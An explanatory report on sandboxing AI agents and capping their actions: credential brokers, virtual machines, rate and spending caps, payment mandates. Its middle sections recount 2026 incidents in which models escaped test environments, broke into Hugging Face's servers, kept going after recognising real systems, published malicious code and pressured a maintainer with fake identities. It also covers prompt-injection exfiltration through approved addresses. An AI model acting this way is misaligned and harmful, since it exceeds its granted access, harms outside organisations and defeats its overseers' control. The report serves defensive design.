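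Passwords and access keys need separate treatment, because a stolen key works from anywhere. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, developers often run an agent's controlling software in the same container as the files it works on, which puts the code that the agent runs next to the credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker instead. The agent sends a request without a password, and the broker, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the password if the destination is approved, so the agent never has a password to reveal. A hijacked agent can still misuse the access while it is running, because the broker will add the password to harmful requests too. This approach mostly rules out work with software that must hold the password itself.

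A separate network protects against a program that has already broken out of its sandbox. In their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues expected advanced AI to need many computers at once, and suggested connecting them to each other within one data centre but not to the internet. Each computer would run the untrusted AI alongside a trusted program that enforces the rules. An AI that escaped from its sandbox could then attack the other computers, but would have no direct route to the outside world. Without an internet connection, the AI couldn't browse the web, send email or use any online service.

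An air gap removes every network connection to the outside, including any link to the company's own systems, so people have to carry data in and out. Babcock and colleagues note that developers may still set up an unofficial connection to get around a technical problem, and that a program could send signals by varying its computer's radio emissions. Shielding against these emissions exists, but its main users are military. An air gap also doesn't stop a program from tampering with the logs or hardware on its own side. It rules out more work than any other layer, including the use of any AI model that runs on its developer's servers, so a company that wanted an air-gapped agent would need a model it could run on its own computers.

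### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three of its products. The isolation boundary differs between products because their users need different things and are not equally able to judge what an agent is about to do.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | User's computer | User's computer |
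| Boundary | Container with gVisor | Process sandbox | Virtual machine |
| Main files at risk | Temporary files | Project folder | Folder the user shares |
| Must the user understand commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a virtual machine |

In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container with its own files, which last only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate. The possible damage is small, but Claude can't work on a folder on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

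Claude Code needs access to programmers' files and command lines to change and run their software. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, partly because users were paying less attention to the requests. The agent can now change files in the project folder without asking, and it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. The sandbox still lets the agent read files, so the network block is needed to stop it from sending out what it reads. A control program outside the sandbox can also run a command without the restrictions if the user approves, so the isolation partly depends on the user's judgement.

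Anthropic considers that reasonable for programmers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom couldn't tell that a line of symbols will delete every temporary file in a folder. It therefore uses a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a limited access token for each session, and cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

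In the first version, the software that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the controlling software outside and kept the agent's code inside, and reports that this made little difference to security. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine doesn't isolate those tools, so a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

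Users of Cowork can share a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode caps the agent's actions inside an isolated space. Even without deletion, an agent that can write to a file may be able to replace its text with nonsense, so a company would still want backups.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's Codex can run on the user's computer or on OpenAI's servers. The local version is similar to Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a process sandbox in which Codex can change files in the current project but has no network access, and must ask the user before going beyond either limit. Users can have a second AI agent review these requests instead. They can also switch off both the sandbox and the approvals, though OpenAI advises against this and companies can prevent their staff from doing it.

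Even in the local sandbox, the agent cannot change some parts of the project folder, including the folder where Git, a widely used version-control program, stores the project's history. If the agent spoils a file, the earlier versions that the user has saved stay intact. Like Cowork's ban on deletion, this restriction makes mistakes easier to undo while leaving the agent otherwise free to work in the sandbox.

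The version of Codex on OpenAI's servers works in two phases. First, a setup process with internet access and any passwords it needs installs the software for the job. The system then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work with no internet access by default. Cowork instead keeps passwords in a different place from the agent's code. The drawback of Codex's approach is that the setup has to install everything the job will need, because the agent can't download another software package later unless the user has allowed internet access.

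### An invoice in the isolated design

The isolated invoice agent could run in a virtual machine like Cowork's, with stricter limits on its files and network. The company could give it one read-only folder of invoices and records, and one folder where it can write its payment list. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the agent also needs permission to contact only those servers. This is an exception to the rule that nothing leaves the company, because the model has to receive the text of each invoice.

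Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 40 boxes of paper at $105 each, a total of $4,200. A program with no AI in it saves the invoice to the read-only folder, next to that morning's copies of the company's orders and supplier records. The agent opens the invoice inside the virtual machine. If the file contains a virus, it infects that machine, which the company can delete at the end of the day.

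The agent then sends the text to the model. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds the company's access key to the request. The proxy rejects any request that already carries a different key, so hidden instructions can't make the agent send the data to an attacker's account with the same developer. The model finds an order for 40 boxes at $105, and the agent adds a line for $4,200 to the payment list. The clerk checks the line, logs in to the bank with a password that has never been in the virtual machine, and makes the payment.

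A false account number could still get out on the payment list, but it helps to restrict the form of the output, as Lampson advised for the bill. If the list contains only an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount, the clerk can take the bank details from the live supplier records. Hidden text in the invoice could still change the amount or the supplier, but it couldn't send the money to an account the company had never approved.

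The isolation also slows some ordinary work and can cause mistakes. If the supplier leaves out the order number, the agent can't email to ask for it, so it marks the invoice as incomplete and leaves the question to the clerk. If a colleague cancels the order at noon, the agent will still approve the invoice, because its copy of the orders dates from that morning.

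## Why does isolation fail?

Isolation can fail because somebody makes a mistake, but some researchers have also argued that perfect containment is mathematically impossible.

### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, a question known as the halting problem.

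Suppose somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer about whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something harmful.

T runs in isolation, so step 1 harms nobody. The new program gets to step 2 only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. The checker could therefore determine whether T stops, for any T and any I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

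Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine when it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would require the impossible checker, so they conclude that no procedure can guarantee containment.

The theorem depends heavily on that definition. A box that blocks everything doesn't qualify, because it also blocks harmless actions. But a box that is allowed to block some harmless actions doesn't have to predict anything. An operating system can't tell in general whether a program will ever stop, but it can shut down any program that has run for an hour. Similarly, a filter on the isolated invoice agent can reject any payment list with extra text in it, without working out why the agent added the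 text. The filter will sometimes reject a useful note, and it won't catch a wrong amount. The theorem rules out a box that blocks every harmful action and no harmless ones, which is much more than most companies need.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, raises a different objection, that the proof is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That suggestion suits today's programming agents poorly, because their job is to write and run new code.

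Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work, though with some errors. They note that people use phone apps every day without proof that the apps are safe, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) claims more broadly that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. He describes restrictions on what an AI can do as "at best temporary safety measures".

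### The leakproof box

A more practical problem is that people need to get something out of an isolated system. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers considers a "leakproof" arrangement, in which researchers create an AI inside a simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave, lists his conditions, which include giving the AI no outside input and going slowly. The researchers have to be able to watch the simulation, but the AI must not see how they react, or it could learn to manipulate them into letting it out.

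An AI system that lets no information out is useless, but once people can observe it, what they see can influence what they do. For example, people may act on the invoice agent's payment list.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a restricted test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full ability.

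In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were meant to use the network only to install software packages, through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. That service had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. The models found previously unknown flaws in the service's software and exploited them to reach the internet through it.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were looking for the answers to a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.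 As a result, much of the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI reports that staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The next day the agents got back on the internet through new flaws, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received its next alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

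By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, credits an AI-assisted system with detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

OpenAI stopped the test and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the wider group of computers. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests where they use tools. It did not monitor the reasoning in this test, and estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight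 during the investigation. In late August, the repairs were still holding up OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents involving six runs. All three happened in tests set up by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers.

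These tests were supposed to have no internet connection, and Claude was told in its instructions there was none. But after a misunderstanding between the two companies, a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so Claude did not need to break out. Its task was to find hidden information on another machine in a fictional network, and it treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

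| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
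| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, so detection took up to about three months. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it initially reached had not noticed anything.

Spot checks would probably have missed these runs. They made up only about one in 23,500, and Anthropic had generally reviewed just a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

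Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a program that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The program blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each test and that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false statement that there is no internet can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

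OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by the same contractor, Irregular, again because of a misconfiguration. Two competing developers had therefore depended on one company to keep their tests isolated.

### A test with internet access

In the same week, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case that differs from the others because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this let the agents download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. The virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of them. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, still counts the case among the escapes.

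The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

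The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is building finer network limits and live monitoring. The case shows what some agents will do without a network boundary, at least when they have a hard security task and reduced safeguards. Because there was no boundary, the case can't show whether one would have held.

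### Approved addresses and home-made parts

A boundary can also leak data while working exactly as designed. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its product for office workers. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. Instructions in a malicious file could direct Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the filter would let them through because the address was approved.

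After this flaw, Anthropic began to describe an approved address as a "capability grant" rather than just a destination, and it changed Cowork's filter to accept only requests tied to the user's own session. OpenAI's package service had a similar weakness. OpenAI had approved it for installing software, but the agents also used it to exchange messages and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. A company approving a service has to consider the service's other features and bugs as well as its intended use.

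Anthropic also found that the well-tested components, which were the virtual machine software, gVisor and the system-call filters, had been reliable. The parts it had built itself failed, including the address filter in Cowork and the start-up process in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the folder's settings.

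Buying a component isn't enough, however. OpenAI's package service was a commercial product from another company. Anthropic explains its own experience by saying that standard isolation tools have survived years of attacks. OpenAI's package service was built to distribute software, not to hold back a capable attacker.

### Isolation from the security team

Many companies run security software that watches their computers for suspicious activity. Running Cowork in a virtual machine protects the computer from the agent, but it also prevents this software from inspecting what the agent is doing, because the virtual machine appears to the software as a single opaque program. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

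A delay of a few hours could matter for the invoice agent. Suppose hidden text in an invoice makes the agent raise an amount at nine in the morning, and the clerk pays it at ten. If the security team collects the logs at night, it finds out after the money has gone. The company could put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but a hijacked agent might tamper with it. Recording traffic at a proxy outside the machine is safer, although it captures only what the agent sends and receives.

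### Are these just faults of set-up?

Most of these failures had ordinary causes that engineers can fix. Somebody left a connection open, nobody checked it, or staff underestimated an alert. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions critics of the "rogue AI" label, who thought evaluators shouldn't be surprised when models hack real systems to complete a hacking task.

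An experiment supports this view. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and controls that its ChatGPT customers get, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. An invoice agent has no instructions to attack anything, so these tests are a poor guide to how often one would break out.

But repairs don't always last. OpenAI fixed its package service in early July, and the agents found another way through within days. Anthropic's August review found no model that had broken through its own sandbox, but it found more misconfigurations that models had used, without compromising anything outside. Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but by then it also blamed the models' alignment, saying they had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

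These are not the only cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour. They include breakouts from test environments, faked results and actions against users' wishes, so the total is not a count of isolation failures.

Even rare mistakes become likely across many environments. Suppose a company runs 100 sealed tests, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that leaves it open. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better checks reduce the chance of each mistake to 0.1%, the figure falls to about 10%, so fixing set-up faults is worthwhile. But a company that runs thousands of tests should still expect an open one occasionally, and capable agents that keep trying different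 routes may well find the opening.

### Would an action cap have helped?

A cap on outside connections would have made the biggest difference to the model that scanned about 9,000 targets. Suppose the network had ended any run that contacted more than 50 new addresses. If the company that the model broke into was equally likely to come anywhere in the order, there was only about a one in 180 chance that the model would have reached it before the cap ended the run.

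The same cap would have done little to stop the malicious package. Mythos 5 needed only one upload, and the package ran on 15 systems in the hour or so it was available. Stopping it would have required a cap of zero uploads, which amounts to isolating the model from the public registry.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why a limit on each agent may not be enough. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 700 agents took part over six days. Hugging Face's log of the attack has more than 17,000 events, or about 24 per agent. If the agents had shared the work evenly and each event had needed one request, a cap of 25 requests per agent would have let nearly all of the attack through. A useful cap would have had to limit the agents' combined requests.

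The cap would also have needed to be somewhere the agents couldn't change it. They gained administrator access to the package service, so they might have been able to switch off a cap enforced there. A separate cap at the edge of OpenAI's network would have been harder to remove.

An automatic cap also doesn't rely on somebody taking an alert seriously. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the right test but let it continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but a cap could stop the run immediately. In most work this would cause some unnecessary interruptions. A test that should have no internet access has no legitimate outside connections, though, so the system could end the run at the first outside connection.

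## How do caps on an agent's actions work?

Action caps can limit how often an agent acts, how much money it commits, how many people or records it affects, or how permanent the result is. The software that enforces a cap can refuse or delay a request that goes over the limit.

### Rate limits

The standard way to limit the rate of actions is a token bucket. Each token is permission for one action (these tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that language models process). Suppose the invoice agent's bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at 4 an hour.

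1. The bucket starts full, with 10 tokens.
2. The payment software adds a token every 15 minutes, unless the bucket already holds 10.
3. When the agent requests a payment, the software looks for a token. If it finds one, it removes the token and makes the payment.
4. If the bucket is empty, the software rejects the request or keeps it waiting until the next token arrives.

In practice the software doesn't need a timer. It stores the number of tokens left after the last request, and works out the current number when the next request comes in:

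tokens now = min(10, tokens after last request + 4 × hours since then)

A bucket with 3 tokens at 14:00 therefore has 6 at 14:45.

The bucket's size sets how many payments the agent can make at once, which is useful because invoices often arrive in batches. The refill rate limits its pace over longer periods. In t hours the agent can make at most 10 + 4t payments, which is 14 in one hour and 42 in an eight-hour day. A company that pays 30 invoices spread over a normal day would rarely reach the limit.

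The token count has to survive a restart. If the software keeps it only in memory and starts each time with a full bucket, an agent that can crash the software can refill its ten tokens that way. An attacker can also use the limit against the company by sending ten forged invoices at nine in the morning, which could use up the bucket and leave genuine suppliers waiting. And a rate limit applies regardless of size, so a $60,000 payment uses one token, the same as a $6 payment.

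### Spending caps

A cap on each payment only requires comparing the payment with the limit, but a cap on a day's spending also requires a running total. Visa's controls for business cards can already limit the amount of each purchase, as well as the total amount and number of approved payments over a day, a week, a month or a chosen range of dates.

These rules can surprise a designer. Visa's daily limit resets at the start of each day, in GMT by default, so a California company that keeps the default gets its Saturday allowance on Friday afternoon. Setting the maximum number of payments to zero removes the maximum. When a limit for a range of dates expires, the card becomes unrestricted unless another rule applies.

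Any cap that resets at midnight also lets an agent spend up to twice the daily amount in a short time, by spending the full amount just before midnight and again just after. A rolling cap avoids this by counting all spending over a period such as the previous 24 hours. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers developers a rolling cap alongside a cap on each payment. A per-payment cap set for one currency doesn't apply to payments in any other. The invoice agent's token bucket reduces the midnight problem, because an agent that has just made ten payments needs two and a half hours to collect another ten tokens.

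The software also has to reserve the money for each payment before it considers the next, or simultaneous requests can together exceed the cap. Suppose the invoice agent has spent $4,600 of its $5,000 for the day and requests two payments of $400 at the same moment. If the software checks both against $4,600 before it records either, it approves both and the total reaches $5,400.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested caps on what agents and their helper agents could together spend on running AI models. The agents overspent in all 30 test runs with a simple shared counter, but never with a counter that handled one request at a time. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning such budgets, mostly from public bug reports, and notes that one agent stuck retrying a failed step can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

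Reserving the right amount of money is hard when the price isn't known in advance. The price of a model's reply, for example, depends on its length. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a company doing $500 of work a day might have to set aside up to $3,000. More accurate estimates reduced the excess to almost nothing, but added one or two seconds to each call. The invoice agent doesn't have this problem, because the amount due is written on the invoice.

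### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are developing a way to attach a spending cap to a payment request, so that both the card network and the agent's owner can check it. The cap is part of a mandate, which states what the agent may buy. The owner signs the mandate digitally, and anyone can check the signature. A hijacked agent can't raise its own limit, because changing the mandate would invalidate the signature, and only the owner's private key can produce a new one.

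One such system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, it dates from September 2025 and its development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. If the owner won't be present for the purchase, the process has three steps:

1. The owner approves a set of limits on a screen that involves no AI model, which produces a signed "open" mandate. The mandate also identifies the agent's own key, so that another agent can't use it.
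2. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in the exact amount and payee and signs a "closed" mandate.
3. The company that supplies the card details checks the closed mandate against the limits in the open one, and the card network may do the same. If the payment breaks a limit, they refuse it.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of payments. To apply the budget, the checker adds the new payment to what the agent has already spent under the mandate. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $850, it can spend at most $150 more. Unlike a daily cap, this budget never resets, so a faulty agent can't spend more than $1,000 however long it runs.

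AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code, rather than a language model, to do the checking. But it leaves one safeguard to the agent, which must not present an open mandate again unless its previous attempt was rejected. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases with the same mandate. A hijacked agent could ignore it, so the checker needs its own record of mandates already presented.

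A cap can also fail if its units are unclear. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the owner writes 50,000 to mean $500 and the checker reads it as dollars, the cap is a hundred times too high.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system is compatible with AP2. Fourez (2026) announced it in March as a joint project with Google, in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. It uses a chain of signatures, from the card provider to the user and from the user to the agent. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), each link expires sooner than the one before. The card provider's signature lasts about a year and the user's permission between a day and 30 days. The agent's final request lasts about five minutes, so a stolen request is of little use an hour later.

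The checks cover the amount, the shop and the payee, while details such as brand, colour and size are only for information. Suppose a user asks for a tennis racket under $300 from a particular shop. The checks would stop a $310 purchase or a purchase from another shop, but wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong racket for $299.

Visa has a similar programme, in which the customer approves an instruction before the agent can get the card details. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a developer guide to the programme, requires every mandate to include an expiry time and a maximum amount, above which the payment is declined, but naming a shop is optional.

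A total budget is harder to enforce when several companies handle the payments, since each may see only some of them. In 2026, EMVCo, which develops technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for a shared record of what the customer has authorised, partly so that companies can track total budgets.

Changing a mandate can also reset the count. According to Dakota's developer documentation, the only way to change a spending limit used to be to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget without warning. The system now carries the total forward. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit and the limit rises to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

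These systems are all recent, and several are still drafts or pilots. Their specifications describe how the checks should work but don't show how often they stop a bad payment. AP2's first version covers cards and similar methods, with bank transfers planned for later, so a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would still need to build the caps into its own payment software.

### Scope caps and staged rollout

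A scope cap limits how many things one action can affect. Suppose the invoice agent is correcting one supplier's address, but its database command leaves out the supplier's number. The command would overwrite the addresses of all 3,000 suppliers. A row limit prevents this by making the change provisionally, counting the altered rows, and cancelling the whole change if there are more than, say, five.

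An email server can limit recipients in the same way, provided it counts each person on a mailing list, since a single list address may reach the whole company. Similarly, payment software could let the agent pay any account that the company has used for at least 30 days, but only one new account a week. That would slow down a fraud that uses many accounts, though it wouldn't stop the first payment to a criminal.

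Some actions are supposed to affect everyone eventually, such as changing the payment terms for all 3,000 suppliers. A scope cap can still make the agent start small. The software applies the change to 30 suppliers and waits two days. It continues to 300, and then to all of them, only if nothing has gone wrong. If complaints or failed payments rise above a set level, it restores the old terms. A mistake that shows up within two days affects 1% of the suppliers, but one that shows up only at the end of the month will have reached all of them.

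Engineers call the first stage of a staged rollout a canary release. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, proposes requiring one for agents' changes, along with automatic triggers for undoing them and checks that the agent can't bypass. The survey found fairly strong evidence that agents can help people look things up and diagnose faults, but much less evidence about agents that make changes themselves. Staged rollout is well established in ordinary software engineering, but it's less certain how well it contains a capable agent, especially if the agent can influence the measurements used to decide whether the rollout continues.

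### Making actions reversible

Reversibility means how fully, how quickly and at what cost somebody can undo an action. A designer can increase it by replacing a permanent action with one that stays provisional for a while.

Soft deletion delays the permanent erasure of records. When the agent deletes a supplier's record, the database marks it as deleted and hides it, and a separate program erases it 30 days later. Until then, removing the mark restores the record. The agent must not have permission to run the erasing program or change the 30-day delay.

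Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites a record with wrong information, so the company also needs backups. They should be in a separate account whose password the agent never has, preferably on storage where they can't be changed for a fixed period. Restoring a 2 a.m. backup after a failure at 5 p.m. still loses everything people entered in between. The company also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If it keeps them for 14 days and discovers the damage on day 20, every remaining copy contains the damage.

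The equivalent for payments is a settlement delay. The payment software accepts the agent's instruction but waits, perhaps for 72 hours, before it sends the money, and a clerk can cancel during that time. Most invoices are due weeks after they arrive, so the delay usually does little harm. Urgent payments need a faster route, but a person should approve them, because otherwise a hijacked agent will mark everything as urgent.

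Once an action has taken effect outside the company, nobody can simply reverse it. The company can only offset it with a second action, called a compensating transaction, such as a refund for an overpayment or a correcting entry in the accounts. If the agent has ordered goods, booked a lorry and paid a deposit before a later step fails, the software can work backwards: ask for the deposit back, cancel the lorry, then cancel the order. Each of these steps can fail or cost money. A regular supplier will probably return an overpayment, but a fraudster won't. Whatever the company can't get back is its residual loss.

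### Why the model can't enforce its own cap

A cap is no use if the agent can avoid it by supplying false information. Suppose the company exempts test payments from the $500 limit, and the payment software relies on the agent to label which payments are tests. An attacker could then get around the limit by hiding text in an invoice that tells the agent to label its payment as a test. The software should instead read the amount and account number from the instruction it is about to send to the bank, and keep the running total where the agent can't edit it.

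Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built a cap of this kind for text tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. An attacker can waste an agent's tokens by feeding it huge documents or repeated error messages. In their design, every request to a model or a tool has to pass through a gateway, which controls the access keys and handles each request in four stages:

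1. The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the longest reply it will allow, and reserves that many from the agent's budget.
2. It records the request and sends it.
3. It reads the actual usage from the provider's records and returns the unused tokens to the budget.
4. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

Suppose a request contains 6,000 tokens and the reply can have up to 2,000. The gateway reserves 8,000. If the reply has only 500, the request and reply used 6,500 in total, and the gateway returns the other 1,500. If the agent had only 7,500 tokens left, the gateway would have refused the request, even though the 6,500 would have fit within the limit. Refusing such requests ensures that the agent never goes over. The gateway doesn't rely on the agent to predict or report its token use.

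Trusted software, not the agent, decides when a step is finished. It checks the business records, for example to see whether an order exists, before it releases the budget for the next step. Each step gets a budget only once, and the agent can't get another by starting again, changing its plan or renaming the step. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the system can draw on a separate recovery pool to try to rescue it. This pool is fixed at the start and never refills.

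Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service tasks. With no attack, an agent using a Qwen model completed 76% of the tasks both with and without the controls. When an attacker inserted 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a tool's reply, the agent used an average of about 913,000 tokens without the controls and about 211,000 with them. The controls helped much less against repeated errors, where they saved about 5% in the heaviest attack.

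The caps also stopped some useful work. In the heaviest attack that repeatedly added junk to the agent's context, the controlled agent completed 43% of its tasks and the uncontrolled one 57%. The recovery pool prevented a much larger drop. Across the three kinds of attack, the controlled agent completed between 55% and 64% of its tasks with the pool, and between 21% and 31% without it. A company that stops its agent at the cap, with no plan for finishing the job, may therefore lose much of the agent's useful work.

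The experiment capped tokens rather than money, and it assumed that nobody could break into the gateway or bypass it. OpenAI's package service shows that a capable agent may do so. The method should still transfer well to payments, because the amount of a payment is easier to determine in advance than the length of a reply.

### A weekend with nobody watching

The caps make it possible to calculate the largest loss that a faulty agent could cause:

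L ≤ (B + r × T) × s − V

L is the loss, and B is the burst allowance, the number of actions the agent can take at once. r is the refill rate, and T is the time until somebody stops the agent. s is the size cap on each action, and V is the amount the company recovers. For L to be a reliable maximum, V should include only money the company is sure to get back.

Suppose the invoice agent goes wrong at 18:00 on Friday, just after the clerk has left, and the clerk stops it at 06:00 on Monday. T is 60 hours. With a full bucket of 10, a refill of 4 an hour and a cap of $500 a payment, the agent can make

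10 + 4 × 60 = 250 payments

and lose 250 × $500 = $125,000. Each payment looks small, but the bucket has refilled all weekend.

A cap of $5,000 per calendar day cuts this to $20,000. If the agent had spent nothing earlier on Friday, it could spend $5,000 on each of four dates, because the weekend includes the last six hours of Friday and the first six of Monday. A rolling 24-hour cap of the same size would allow $5,000 at 18:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, or $15,000 in total.

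With a 72-hour hold, the first payment wouldn't leave until 18:00 on Monday, so the clerk could still cancel every payment on Monday morning.

| Limits in force | Largest loss if the clerk acts at 06:00 on Monday |
|---|---|
| $500 a payment and the token bucket | $125,000 |
| Also $5,000 per calendar day | $20,000 |
| $5,000 per rolling 24 hours instead | $15,000 |
| Calendar-day cap and 72-hour hold | $0, if the clerk cancels every bad payment |

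The hold works only if it lasts longer than the time nobody is watching. If Monday is a public holiday and the clerk returns at 06:00 on Tuesday, 84 hours have passed, and any payment made in the first 12 hours has already gone out. The calendar-day cap could let through $5,000 on Friday and another $5,000 early on Saturday. The clerk also has to recognise the bad payments, which will be harder if they are mixed with genuine ones.

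The company can also reduce T. Visa's controls can send an alert when spending reaches a chosen percentage of the limit. If somebody responded to an alert and stopped the agent within an hour, the loss before any recovery would be at most $5,000 with the daily cap, or $7,000 without it. The same controls can restrict a card to business hours, which would have prevented all of the weekend's losses but wouldn't help with a fault during those hours.

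The formula covers one agent. Ten agents with the same limits could lose ten times as much, unless they share a single count.

### Harm that a money cap doesn't limit

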